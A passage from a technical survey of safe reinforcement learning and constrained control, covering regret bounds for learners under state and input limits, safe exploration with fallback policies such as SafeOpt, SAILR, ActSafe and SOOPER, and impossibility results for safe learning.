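Changing policies gradually almost removes the problem. If the learner moves from one policy to the other in 100 equal steps, it overcorrects each disturbance by at most 1% of the amount in the sudden switch. What remains of these errors adds up to at most 0.005, so the state can exceed 1.5 by at most that much. The learner can allow for this by planning with a limit of 1.495.

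Li, Das and Na Li had used such slow changes in earlier work with a known model. With an unknown model, the set of policies that the learner can certify as safe changes whenever its estimates do. The new set may not contain the old policy, and a straight path between the old and new policies may pass through policies in neither set. The 2021 algorithm, SafeTransit, therefore picks an intermediate policy that belongs to both sets, moves slowly to it, and then moves slowly to the new policy. Both sets are convex, so each part of the path stays inside one of them.

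### The T^(2/3) theorem

The full algorithm divides the run into stretches, each twice as long as the last, without resetting the system. In each stretch it first explores, then updates its model, and then follows its best certified policy without exploration noise. In a run of a million steps, the last stretch has about 500,000 steps, and the algorithm explores for about 6,300 of them.

The noise-free part lowers the regret bound. Exploration noise of size s uses up room inside the limits, so it adds about s to the regret per step, compared with about s² without constraints. If the learner explored throughout the run, its regret per step would be about s + 1/(s√T), and the best choice of s would give total regret of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 for a million steps. Concentrating the exploration in short periods and running without noise the rest of the time reduces this to order T^(2/3).

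The theorem assumes that the learner starts with a set of models that contains the true one and is small enough for a single linear policy to stabilize every model in it. It also assumes that some linear policy satisfies all the limits with room to spare, and that the noise is bounded but varied enough to reveal the dynamics. Under these assumptions, the states stay within their limits with high probability, and the inputs always do, because the estimated disturbances cannot exceed the known range.

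Regret is measured against the best linear policy that satisfies the constraints for all permitted noise. Li and colleagues show that the bound also holds against a standard form of robust model predictive control, whose long-run average cost equals that of a safe linear policy.

The bound grows quickly with the size of the system. For a quadrotor model with 12 state variables, four inputs, and an upper and lower limit on each, the dimensions multiply the bound by about 56,000, compared with 14 in the unconstrained case.

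### How truncation speeds up learning

Schiffer and Janson reduced the rate to √T for systems with one state variable and one input. They put bounds on the expected next state, ax + bu. If the noise never exceeds w, this is equivalent to a robust constraint on the state itself, with each bound moved outward by w. The formulation also works for unbounded noise.

The comparator is the best truncated linear policy, which follows u = −Kx except where a bound requires a different action. Truncation helps most when one bound is much tighter than the other. If a room may be ten degrees above its target but only one degree below, a linear policy must correct deviations in both directions equally strongly. A truncated policy can correct weakly on the warm side and strongly near the cold limit.

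Truncation also produces informative data. In the earlier example, two systems look identical under u = −0.27x. If the expected next state may not exceed 1, this policy must be truncated at x = 2, where it would lead to 1.46 in both systems. In the system with a = b = 1, a truncated policy applies u = −1 instead, which makes the expected next state exactly 1. The same input leads to 0.954 in the system with a = 1.027 and b = 1.1, so the learner can tell the systems apart without adding exploration noise.

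Schiffer and Janson (2024) call this free exploration. If the noise often pushes the system to where truncation is necessary, the model error shrinks as 1/√t after t steps. The loss per step is still proportional to the error, but summing 1/√t over T steps gives only about 2√T, or 2,000 for a million steps.

If the noise is too small for this, their 2024 algorithm pays for exploration. It applies random inputs around a safe policy for about 1/ν² steps, which reduces the model error to ν. The regret is then of order

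√T + νT + 1/ν²

The first term comes from random variation in the noise, the second from planning and keeping margins with an imperfect model, and the third from exploration. With ν = T^(−1/3), the total is of order T^(2/3). For a million steps, ν is 0.01 and the last two terms are 10,000 each.

The 2024 theorems apply to many kinds of truncated policy, provided their costs meet two smoothness conditions. The change in the chosen policy's average cost must be at most proportional to a small model error, and the change in total future cost must be at most proportional to a small shift in the starting state. The 2025 paper proves that truncated linear policies meet both conditions.

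That paper also obtains √T regret for any noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The learner explores for about √T steps, which brings its model error down to order T^(−1/4). It then decides which of two situations it is in.

If the noise is large compared with the bounds, the learner uses truncated policies and relies on the free exploration that comes from the bounds often taking effect. If the noise is small, the unconstrained policy rarely reaches the bounds, so the learner uses it and corrects the input only when necessary. The fraction of steps that need correction is at most of order T^(−1/4), and each correction adds about T^(−1/4) to the regret. Over a million steps, the learner would correct about 3% of them, adding about 0.03 each time and 1,000 in total.

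Schiffer and Janson still assume that the learner initially knows the noise distribution, the length of the run, a range for a and b, and a policy that keeps the expected next state slightly inside the bounds. With less initial knowledge, sublinear regret can be impossible even for a linear system.

These results leave open whether √T regret is achievable for all noise distributions in higher dimensions. With one state and one input, the right input can always bring the expected next state back inside the bounds. But a pendulum moving outward has to slow down before it can turn back, so a policy that corrects only the next step may act too late.

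### Scaling back an optimistic policy

Hutchinson and colleagues reached √T in many dimensions in April 2026, using chance constraints and Gaussian noise. They describe a policy by the covariance it produces, meaning how widely the states and inputs spread and how they vary together. When a linear policy has run long enough for this spread to settle, the state and input together, written z, have a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. A chance constraint then becomes a simple limit:

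P(α·z ≤ β) ≥ 1 − δ exactly when αᵀΣα ≤ ( β / q )²

Here q is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian draw exceeds with probability δ. For δ = 1%, q is 2.33, so keeping a state variable below 1 requires a standard deviation of at most 0.43. The expected cost is also linear in Σ. If the matrices were known, a computer could find the best covariance by semidefinite programming, which optimises a linear function over positive semidefinite matrices, and then compute the policy from that covariance.

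The learner does not know A and B, so it first chooses an optimistic covariance, relaxing the equation that links Σ to the dynamics by enough to cover the model error. The comparator's covariance remains an option, apart from small adjustments to the limit, so the optimistic choice should have a cost no higher than the comparator's. But the corresponding policy may be unsafe on the real system.

The learner then mixes this covariance with that of a policy it knows to be safe:

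Σ = φ Σ_optimistic + (1 − φ) Σ_safe

The algorithm mixes an optimistic policy with a safe one, giving the optimistic policy the largest share φ for which the mixture satisfies the limit after adding a margin for model error. Suppose the largest permitted variance is 1. The optimistic policy has a predicted variance of 1 and needs a margin of 0.3, while the safe policy has a variance of 0.5 and needs a margin of 0.1. The mixture is safe if 1.3φ + 0.6(1 − φ) ≤ 1, so φ can be at most about 0.57. When the margins shrink to 0.03 and 0.01, φ rises to about 0.94.

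In a linear bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses a vector and receives a noisy reward that is linear in that vector on average. The safe version adds a linear constraint with unknown coefficients. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh introduced a method for this safe version in 2024, and Gangrade and Saligrama refined it in 2025. The learner picks the vector with the highest optimistic reward estimate, then shrinks it towards a known safe choice until the vector is certain to satisfy the constraint.

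The state covariance in a control system takes time to adjust to a new policy, whereas a choice in a bandit problem takes full effect at once because there is no state. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore move the target covariance only a fraction of order 1/√T of the way towards its new value at each step. The learner also ignores the most recent data, from a number of steps proportional to log T. Its current policy then doesn't depend on recent noise, so the state is Gaussian given the older data, and the learner can calculate the risk of violating a constraint. It chooses a new target only when the data become substantially more informative, which happens a logarithmic number of times.

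The regret is lower than T^(2/3) because of how the margin is computed. Li and colleagues base their margin on the largest possible model error in any direction, so the learner has to explore every direction. Hutchinson and colleagues weight the error by how often the policy visits each combination of state and input, so running the policy produces data where the margin is large. A counting argument like the one for LC³ then shows that the total regret from scaling back is of order √T.

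The theorem assumes that applying no input keeps the system stable and satisfies the constraints with a margin. If a different linear policy does this, the learner can keep applying that policy and learn what input to add to it.

### Which results are comparable

The results differ in the limits they enforce, the knowledge they require and the policy they compare against.

| Source | Dimensions | Limits | Known beforehand | Comparator | Guarantee |
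|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simchowitz and Foster | Many | None | A stabilizing policy | Best linear policy | √T regret |
| Dean and colleagues | Many | Robust, on states and inputs | Rough model with error bounds | Best safe linear policy | Cost of the final policy |
| Li and colleagues | Many | Robust, on states and inputs | Small set of models, a stabilizing policy | Best safe linear policy | T^(2/3) regret |
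| Schiffer and Janson, 2024 | One | On the expected next state | Range for a and b, a safe policy | Best policy in a smooth truncated class | T^(2/3) regret, or √T with large noise |
| Schiffer and Janson, 2025 | One | On the expected next state | Range for a and b, a safe policy | Best truncated linear policy | √T regret |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Many | Chance, on states and inputs | A safe, stabilizing policy | Best linear policy within the same risk | √T regret |

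Schiffer and Janson's 2025 result improves on Li and colleagues' in the setting where both apply, which is one-dimensional systems with bounded noise and no limits on the input. The two results' constraints are equivalent there, but Schiffer and Janson's comparator is at least as strong and their regret grows more slowly.

Hutchinson and colleagues' √T regret bound does not improve on Li and colleagues' T^(2/3) bound in the same way, because both the learner and its comparator may take risks that a robust constraint forbids. A 1% risk at each step allows an average of 10,000 violations in a run of a million steps. Cutting the per-step risk δ to one in 100 million would limit the chance of any violation over the whole run to 1%. The required margin would grow only from 2.33 to 5.6 standard deviations, but the constants in the theorem grow as a power of 1/δ. If δ must shrink in proportion to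 1/T, the theorem as stated no longer guarantees √T regret.

The constants also make these bounds a poor guide to real machines. In Hutchinson and colleagues' proof, the initial exploration lasts at least 90,000√T steps, so it would fill any run shorter than about 8 billion steps, or almost 13 years at 20 steps per second. None of the four papers with regret bounds for constrained systems reports simulations in its main text, so they do not show how the algorithms perform in runs of practical length.

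The √T lower bound still applies to constrained problems in general, because very loose limits leave the problem effectively unconstrained. No higher lower bound is known for robust constraints in many dimensions, and Li and colleagues list finding one as future work. The T^(2/3) rate may therefore be a limitation of current algorithms rather than of the problem. For the unconstrained problem, the first computationally efficient method with a regret bound achieved T^(2/3) in 2018, but others reached √T within about a year.

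## Starting from a safe fallback policy and widening what is known to be safe

With little data, a learner can certify only a few policies as safe, and the best policy may not be among them. If the learner only seeks high reward within this set, the set may never grow, because the highest-reward policies do not always produce the data needed to certify others.

Suppose a legged robot has nine speed settings with known rewards. It earns 5 at a walk (setting 2), 4 at setting 3 and 3 at an awkward jog (setting 4). From there the reward rises steadily to 10 at a run (setting 8). Each setting also has a stability margin, which must not be negative and differs by at most 1 between neighbouring settings. The margin is 1 everywhere, but the learner has measured it only at setting 2, so it can certify only settings 1 to 3 as safe.

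A learner that chooses settings only for their reward will walk forever. It keeps measuring the margin at setting 2, never certifies setting 4, and loses 5 per episode compared with running. Optimism about rewards doesn't help, because the rewards are already known. A learner that tries setting 3 finds a margin of 1 there, which certifies setting 4. Trying settings 3 to 7 once each certifies the run at a total loss of 23.5, less than the walking learner loses in five episodes.

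### Settings that certify their neighbours

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies this idea but replaces the fixed limit on how fast the margin can change with a Gaussian process. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses it to tune a quadrotor's controller, and counts parameters as safe if their performance stays above a threshold. Within the certified set, SafeOpt identifies the parameters that might be best and those whose tests might certify new ones, then tests the one whose performance is most uncertain. On the legged robot, it would soon move from setting 2, which it has already measured, to setting 3.

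SafeOpt treats each trial as one choice with one result. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) notes that ignoring how decisions change the state leads to simpler algorithms with stronger guarantees. But SafeOpt has to keep track of the whole certified set. A controller with three gains and 100 values for each has a million possible settings, and one with ten gains has 10²⁰. Neural network policies have far more than ten parameters.

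### Safe regions that grow with data

In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the approach from settings to states, using Lyapunov functions. Suppose that under a fallback policy the state follows

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + c xₜ³

where the learner knows only that c is between −0.5 and 0.5. The Lyapunov function x² decreases as long as the next state is closer to zero than the present one. In the worst case this holds for |x| < 1, so the learner can explore that region and rely on the fallback to bring the system back. Once data show that c is at most 0.125 in size, the region extends to |x| < 2.

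The most useful data come from the edge of the region. The cubic term is eight times as large at x = 1 as at x = 0.5, so with equal noise, one measurement at x = 1 is as informative about that term as 64 measurements at x = 0.5. Wendl and colleagues point out two practical drawbacks of the 2017 method, which relied on resetting the system by hand at every time step and on dividing the state space into a grid.

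A certified region can also grow because the fallback improves. Rabiee and Safari improve it by training an extra backup policy on data from where the task policy tries to go, so the network doesn't have to learn manoeuvres for the entire state space.

Instead of storing a region, a predictive safety filter searches at each step for a sequence of inputs that starts with the proposed one, respects the limits despite model error, and ends in a set already known to be safe. If it finds one, it applies the proposed input. Otherwise, it continues with the last safe sequence it found. A more accurate model makes more sequences acceptable, but, as with RL-CBF, the filter does not encourage exploration.

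Wabersich and Zeilinger, who developed such filters, also proposed Bayesian model predictive control in 2020. The method plans by Thompson sampling and has a Bayesian regret bound. It needs a restart before every episode, and its safety result limits the expected number of unsafe episodes but does not rule them out.

### Treating an intervention as the end of the episode

A learner with a fallback policy needs a rule for when to use it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR, in which the fallback takes over when the proposed input is riskier than the fallback's own by more than a set threshold. In the training data, the episode ends at that point with a reward of −1. Any standard algorithm for unconstrained problems can therefore learn to avoid interventions, and the final policy can run without the fallback.

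The final policy's risk of failure exceeds the fallback's by at most ε, where ε measures how far the learning algorithm is from the best policy for the modified problem. Its loss of reward compared with the comparator is at most

2P/(1 − γ) + ε

Here γ is the discount factor, and P is the probability that the comparator would trigger an intervention. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible discounted total reward is 100. If the comparator would trigger an intervention in one in ten episodes, the final policy may lose 20, no matter how long it trains.

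SAILR is easy to apply because the fallback only has to be safe from the starting state. The learner may also use its data to refine the intervention rule and so reduce P. Wendl and colleagues object that no stated condition ensures that P shrinks to zero. If the rule never changes, the learner on the legged robot could master every permitted speed without ever running.

### Expanding first and seeking reward later

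*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) makes expanding the set of policies certified as safe an explicit goal. The learner starts with some safe policies and a Gaussian process model of the dynamics. In the first phase, it ignores the task reward and runs the certified policy expected to visit the states and inputs where the model is most uncertain. In the second phase, it seeks reward using policies from the enlarged set.

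In the theoretical version, a new policy joins the set if it is so close to a certified one that switching to it cannot push the safety cost over the budget. This rule is extremely conservative. For the trolley with 1 centimetre of noise, episodes of 200 steps and a safety cost of at most 1 per step, it assumes the cost could rise by 400,000 times the difference in speed in metres per second, counting only the input's effect on the motion. With 1 unit of budget left, the two policies could differ by only 0.0000025 metres per second at every step. The practical version checks directly whether a policy meets the budget under the plausible models.

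After enough exploration, the final policy is within ε of the best one that a given number of expansions can reach. This bounds only simple regret. The number of episodes required for each expansion grows as H⁶/ε² and also depends on other factors. For H = 200 and ε equal to 10% of the maximum total reward, H⁶/ε² is 160 billion.

The experiments needed far less data. With Gaussian process models, ActSafe explored a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole for ten episodes and incurred no safety cost. A version that relied on the average model incurred safety costs but reached a higher final reward. On three navigation tasks with rewards only at the goal, ActSafe did much better than a version that sought reward from the start, which is direct evidence that expansion helps. These tasks used camera images, and the learner first collected 200,000 steps of data without having to be safe.

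### When the fallback takes over in SOOPER

SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, seeks reward and enlarges the certified set at the same time. It limits the expected safety cost to a budget b, with later costs discounted by γ per step. Let Cₜ be the discounted cost so far in the episode. Let Q(x, u) be a pessimistic forecast of the cost of applying u now and following the fallback from then on. The learned policy keeps control as long as

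Cₜ + γᵗ Q(xₜ, uₜ) < b

Otherwise the fallback takes over for the rest of the episode.

Finding the worst plausible model for this forecast is intractable. SOOPER instead simulates the average model and adds a penalty of λσ(x, u) at every step, where σ is the model's uncertainty. The weight λ is large enough that the forecast exceeds the expected cost under every plausible model.

Suppose a car has a budget of 10, and ignore discounting.

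| Situation | Cost so far | Average forecast | Uncertainty penalty | Total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | Learned policy |
| The next step | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 11 | Fallback |
| The same step after more data | 5 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 9.75 | Learned policy |

The switch in the second row happens early enough because the test one step earlier already included the cost of one more learned input followed by the fallback. Repeating this argument at every step proves that the expected total cost stays within the budget. The third row shows expansion, where more data reduce the penalty and the learned policy may now take an action that previously triggered the fallback. The algorithm does this without having to list which policies are safe.

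The learned policy can also visit states that the fallback would avoid, as long as enough of the budget remains to recover from them.

The value of λ in the proof is very large:

λ = [γ/(1 − γ)] · (1 + √n) β / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, β is the width of the confidence band in standard deviations, and costs and the kernel are at most 1. With γ = 0.99, n = 2, β = 2 and s = 0.01, λ is about 48,000. To keep the total penalty below 1, the model's uncertainty would have to be about 50,000 times smaller than the noise at every step. Reaching that level at a single state by averaging independent measurements would take more than two billion of them. A learner that used this value of λ could spend a very long time under the fallback's control.

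### One bonus for exploration and expansion

SOOPER trains its policy in simulated episodes drawn from the learned model. An episode ends wherever the fallback would take over, and the policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the fallback would earn from there. If the fallback would earn 20 and a safe alternative earns 30, the policy learns to take the alternative. If nothing better is available, the policy loses little reward by handing over to the fallback. SAILR instead gives a fixed reward of −1, regardless of how much the fallback would earn.

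Training maximises the expected discounted sum of

simulated reward + (λ₁ + λ₂) σ(x, u)

The weight λ₁ encourages the kind of exploration that unconstrained learners need, and λ₂ encourages expansion. Both reward visits to uncertain states and inputs, so one bonus serves both purposes. On the legged robot, a large enough bonus would make setting 3 more attractive than another episode of walking. As the uncertainty shrank, the task reward would again outweigh the bonus. The safety budget isn't a constraint during training, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve the problem.

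### The regret bound and its assumptions

The comparator is the best policy whose expected safety cost is strictly below the budget. The theorem assumes the following:

- The noise is Gaussian, and the dynamics, reward and cost are Lipschitz continuous with known constants.
- The dynamics have a known limit on their complexity, as measured by a known kernel, and the confidence sets contain the true dynamics throughout learning.
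- The fallback meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.
- From every state, the fallback's future safety cost on the real system is no higher than the comparator's.
- The fallback chooses its inputs at random, from a Gaussian cut off at the input limits.

With high probability, every episode's policy then meets the expected budget, and

Regret(N) ≤ order Γ^(7/2) √N

where Γ is the maximum information gain, a measure of how much there is to learn about the dynamics.

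The proof splits the loss in each episode into two parts. The first arises when the fallback interrupts the comparator unnecessarily. The comparator would stay within budget by a gap g even if the fallback took over, so an interruption requires enough uncertainty to fill that gap. By Markov's inequality, the probability of an interruption is at most proportional to the expected uncertainty divided by g. The second part comes from planning with an imperfect model and is also proportional to the uncertainty along the path. The bonus makes the learned policy visit enough uncertain states to cover both parts, so an episode with a large loss yields informative data, as in the proof for LC³.

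The squared uncertainties add up to order Γ over all episodes, so the uncertainties themselves add up to order √(NΓ). The regret bound multiplies this by a factor proportional to β⁶. Since β grows as √Γ, that factor is of order Γ³, which gives Γ^(7/2) √N in total. (The last line of the published proof prints a lower power of β, apparently by mistake, since an earlier lemma gives the power that the theorem needs.)

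The factor also contains 1/g², whereas the earlier bounds for constrained Markov decision processes divide by the fallback's margin only once. If the best policies use almost the whole budget, g is tiny and the bound becomes very large.

The fallback has to be random so that it sometimes applies inputs similar to the comparator's. The learner must find out what those inputs do, even in states where the switching rule doesn't yet allow the comparator's inputs. Learning from the fallback in this way introduces a factor of exp(D²/2v²) into the proof, and the regret bound contains its square. Here D is the width of the input range and v is the standard deviation of the fallback's inputs before they are cut off. For inputs between −1 and 1, the factor is 7 if v is 1, about 3,000 if v is 0.5, and 5 × 10²¹ if v is 0.2. The bound is therefore useless for a nearly deterministic fallback, which many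 engineers would prefer.

The fourth assumption can also fail, because a fallback that is cautious from the start may recover badly from unusual states. Wendl and colleagues show that in that case SOOPER converges to the best policy from which the fallback can always recover within the budget. This policy may be worse than the comparator.

### Information gain and the choice of kernel

Information gain measures how much N well-chosen measurements can reduce uncertainty about an unknown function. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

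Γ = max ½ log det( I + K/s² )

where K contains the kernel values between the N measured points, and the maximum is over the choice of points. Suppose the kernel gives each point a prior variance of 1 and the noise variance s² is 0.01. One measurement gains 2.3. A second one at the same point raises the total only to 2.7, while a second one at an unrelated point raises it to 4.6. A smooth kernel makes nearby points closely related, so new measurements soon add little and Γ grows slowly. A rough kernel lets Γ grow much faster.

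In SOOPER's regret bound, Γ is computed over about N log N measurements because the proof lets episodes grow longer as learning continues. If Γ grows as N^κ, ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows as N^(1/2 + 7κ/2), which is sublinear only if κ is below 1/7.

For a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν with D input dimensions, the best known bound has κ = D/(2ν + D), so ν must exceed 3D. The pendulum has two state variables and one control input, so D = 3. The table omits constants, and the Matérn rows also omit logarithmic factors.

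| Kernel, with D = 3 | Growth of Γ | Regret bound | Sublinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | log N | (log N)^3.5 √N | Yes |
| Squared exponential | (log N)⁴ | (log N)¹⁴ √N | Yes |
| Matérn, ν = 10 | N^0.13 | N^0.96 | Yes |
| Matérn, ν = 2.5 | N^0.38 | N^1.81 | No |

The theorem gives no useful bound for the Matérn kernels engineers often choose, with ν = 1.5 or 2.5. A quadrotor model with 12 state variables and four inputs would need ν above 48. The squared exponential kernel always qualifies, but for the pendulum (log N)¹⁴ √N falls below N only after about 10⁶⁰ episodes. The theorem therefore gives no useful estimate of how long a real robot would take to learn.

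### From simulation to a race car

In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, measured uncertainty by how much the networks' predictions differed, and also learned the reward and cost functions. No theorem guarantees that such an ensemble contains the true dynamics, so the experiments test the method's design more than its proof.

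The first tests of SOOPER used five simulated tasks in which the fallback had trained under different dynamics, such as another pole length or a simpler tyre model. SOOPER kept the average cost within the budget throughout learning on all five. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that also met the budget. The comparison included SAILR and two methods without safety guarantees during learning. Each cost estimate averaged 128 trajectories, so individual trajectories may have exceeded the budget.

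SOOPER also learned to swing up a pole on a cart from small greyscale images, achieving near-optimal reward without exceeding the budget. In another test, the fallback was learned from 2 million recorded transitions of a simulated navigation task instead of in a simulator. SOOPER improved on this fallback and outperformed the other methods while staying within the budget.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car running at 60 Hz, with delays in its motors and position measurements. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback came from a simulator, and the car then learned on the real track. Over five random seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward and kept the measured cost within the constraint throughout. The cost depended on the car's kinetic energy when it hit a tyre, so a gentle touch added less cost than a crash.

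Further simulations show that the fallback was useful both for preventing harm and as a starting point for learning. When the navigation task's target shrank to half its radius, learners that started from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes. A learner that started from the fallback's policy and used simple braking for safety met the constraint but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

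In two other tasks, removing the early endings from the simulated episodes raised safety costs, because the policy no longer learned to avoid triggering the fallback. Regret was lowest with an intermediate bonus, since a small bonus did not expand the safe region and a large one made the learner explore too much.

### Requiring exploration instead of rewarding it

Vignola and colleagues, several of whom also wrote SOOPER, removed the bonus in May 2026. Their algorithm, SBSRL, maximises the task reward but requires each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty. This requirement has no effect if the highest-reward policy is already informative enough. When no certified policy can meet it, exploration stops and the algorithm returns its final policy.

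SBSRL checks safety by drawing many models at random and requiring the policy to meet a slightly reduced budget under all of them. The proof requires enough draws for at least one model to be close to the true dynamics everywhere, and that number grows exponentially with the state dimension. If each state variable contributes 5 to the exponent, a 1% chance of failure requires about 100,000 models for two state variables and 5 × 10²⁶ for twelve. In the experiments, far fewer models were enough.

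On a simulated pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy faster than versions of ActSafe that only explored for their first three or five episodes. A race car that started from recorded data improved its reward and stayed safe over three seeds, while a version that used only the average estimate had higher costs.

The number of episodes SBSRL needs grows as Γ³/ε². For a Matérn kernel, this is finite when ν exceeds D, a much weaker requirement than SOOPER's, which is that ν exceed 3D. But SBSRL's result bounds only simple regret, so SOOPER has the stronger kind of guarantee where its theorem applies.

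Both groups acknowledge two limits: their guarantees cover the expected cost of an episode, not the risk in particular states, and their methods need someone to reset the machine between episodes. A robot that learns in one uninterrupted run would also have to find its own way back from wherever it explores.

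## When safety makes low regret impossible

The legged robot in the earlier example could progress from walking to running because its stability margin was 1 at every setting. Suppose the margin is 0.5 instead. The margins of neighbouring settings can still differ by up to 1, so if the learner measures 0.5 at a walk, the margin on either side could be as low as −0.5. The learner can certify only walking, and more walking repeats a measurement it already has. Running is safe and would earn 5 more than walking, but a learner that uses only certified settings loses that 5 in every episode.

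*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) proves a more general version, in which regret is at least cT if two conditions hold. First, every certified input is worse than the best safe input by at least c. Second, even knowing the constraint exactly at every certified input would leave each other input unsafe under some plausible model.

Their example is a limit v·u ≤ b on the input u, where v is an unknown vector of length at most 1. If b is zero and the learner knows only that u = 0 is safe, it has to apply zero forever, so its measurements of v·u are pure noise. If b is positive, every input of length up to b is safe for every plausible v, and the learner can use these inputs to estimate v. With d input dimensions and linear losses, Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm then achieves regret of order (d/b)√T, up to logarithmic factors. For a related problem with a finite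 set of options, *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) gives a lower bound that contains √T divided by the safety margin. A thin margin therefore makes regret large in these problems, but regret becomes linear in T only when the margin is zero.

Sridharan and Yoo state their impossibility result for learners that are safe with high probability, but their argument covers only learners that never leave the certified set. A learner that may take small risks can sometimes achieve low regret. Suppose 1,000 uncertified settings are equally good and at most one is dangerous. A learner that picks one at random and keeps it has at most a 0.1% risk under every model, and no regret if all the settings are safe. A result for chance constraints must account for how much risk the learner is allowed.

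### Commitment and the information before it

Saligrama does this by comparing the true model with a plausible alternative. The learner commits at the first input after which no safe continuation exists under the alternative. It chooses that input before seeing the resulting measurement, so only information collected earlier can justify the choice.

The thermal device from the earlier example illustrates this. Each command u, between 0 and 1, earns a reward of u and uses up wu² of a reserve that never refills, where w is the device's wear. After each command, the learner measures wu plus Gaussian noise. Let the initial reserve and the noise's standard deviation both be 1. The device is in fact new (w = 0), but the learner cannot rule out w = 1. The learner commits when the sum of its squared commands exceeds 1, because a device with w = 1 would then have overrun its reserve.

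Saligrama measures information in nats, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable the data are under the true model than under the alternative. For this device, a command u yields u²/2 nats. The squared commands add up to at most 1 before commitment, so the learner can collect at most 0.5 nats, however long the run.

Write I for the most information that any safe policy can collect before commitment, δ for the permitted probability of a violation, and G for the reward that is available under the true model only by committing. Then every policy that is safe under both models has

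Regret ≥ G · ( ½e^(−I) − δ ) − R

where R is a small correction for runs that violate safety. The proof has three steps.

1. Under the alternative, commitment leads to a violation. A safe policy may therefore commit with probability at most δ if the alternative is true.
2. The data up to commitment determine whether the learner commits. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, the probability of not committing under the true model plus the probability of committing under the alternative is at least ½e^(−I). The second probability is at most δ, so the learner fails to commit under the true model with probability at least ½e^(−I) − δ.
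3. Whenever the learner fails to commit, it forgoes G. Multiplying G by the probability from step 2 gives the bound.

In a run of 10,000 steps, a controller told the device is new applies full commands and earns 10,000. The best plan that never commits applies 0.01 at every step and earns 100, so G is 9,900. Saligrama sets δ to 1/T², which here is one in 100 million. With I = 0.5, the learner fails to commit with probability at least 0.30 and loses at least 3,000, or about 30% of the best reward. That percentage stays about the same in longer runs, so regret grows linearly.

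The true loss is much larger. Saligrama also gives a sharper bound, which uses the exact divergence between the two commitment probabilities. For this device, we can calculate the best achievable result. A learner that spends the whole permitted budget on measurements can combine them into one estimate of the wear, with a standard deviation of 1. To keep the risk for a worn device at 1%, the learner may commit only if the estimate is below 1 − 2.33 = −1.33, which happens only 9% of the time for a new device.

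| Permitted risk δ | Chance of not committing, simple bound | Sharper bound | Best possible learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | at least 20% | at least 50% | 61% |
| 1% | at least 29% | at least 78% | 91% |
| One in 100 million | at least 30% | at least 96% | 99.9998% |

### Why waiting does not help

In most learning problems, a learner can average out noise by taking more measurements. Here, smaller commands make the reserve last longer, but each measurement is less informative by the same factor, so a hundred commands of 0.1 yield the same 0.5 nats as one command of 1. Once the reserve is gone, the learner can only apply commands of zero, for which a new device and a worn one produce identical data.

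Longer runs require more evidence because δ is smaller. Committing reliably takes about log(1/δ) nats, which is 18.4 nats for a run of 10,000 steps. A better estimator cannot close the gap between 18.4 and 0.5 nats.

With a different machine or sensor, the learner can collect enough information without committing. If 0.01 of the reserve returns at every step, it can collect the 18.4 nats in about 3,600 steps. If 0.1 returns, it needs about 360. A sensor that measures the remaining reserve works even without replenishment. Suppose the learner uses commands that would take half the reserve of a worn device, and then stops. The reserve is then 1 if the device is new and 0.5 if it is worn. Each later measurement adds 0.125 nats without using any of the reserve, so about 150 measurements are enough.

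A learner can have sublinear regret without adapting. If the true wear is 0.25 instead of zero, the best safe reward over 10,000 steps is only 200. A learner that treats the device as fully worn earns 100. Its regret grows as √T, the same rate as in many positive results, yet it earns only half of the best safe reward however long it runs.

### A linear system with linear regret

The same obstacle can arise in linear regulation with a quadratic cost. The following is a numerical case of a system that Saligrama analyses:

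xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + sₜ − pₜ − qₜ

cost at step t = xₜ₊₁² + 0.1( pₜ² + qₜ² )

At each step, a push sₜ of +1 or −1 disturbs the system, and the learner sees the push before acting. Two actuators, p and q, can each counter the push with a command between −1 and 1. One of them drains a hidden reserve of 1 by the square of its command, but the learner does not know which one. The learner receives a measurement of the draining actuator's command, with noise of standard deviation 2. It knows the equation of motion exactly and observes the state without error.

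Suppose q drains the reserve. A controller designed with this information sets p equal to the push, which keeps the state at zero for a cost of 0.1 per step. A learner that has not ruled out that p drains the reserve instead can safely issue only one full-strength command from p in the entire run, and likewise only one from q. Almost every push therefore goes uncorrected, and the average cost is at least 0.44 per step, which is at least 0.34 more than the informed controller's.

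The learner can collect at most about 0.5 nats of information before it commits, so it loses at least 30% of this difference, or 0.10 per step. Over a million steps, its regret is at least about 100,000, whereas √T regret would be 1,000. Reversing a command's sign does not restore the reserve, because the drain depends on the command's square.

Even a slight possible drain on the reserve can make low regret impossible. Saligrama considers a version where commands cannot be negative and, under the alternative, the useful actuator drains the reserve at only 1/√T of the normal rate, which is a thousandth for a million steps. The actuator could then deliver 1,000 times as much before commitment, but countering the disturbance throughout the run takes a million times as much as countering it for one step. Such a small drain is also almost undetectable. In long runs, the learner loses nearly all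 the advantage that knowing the truth would give.

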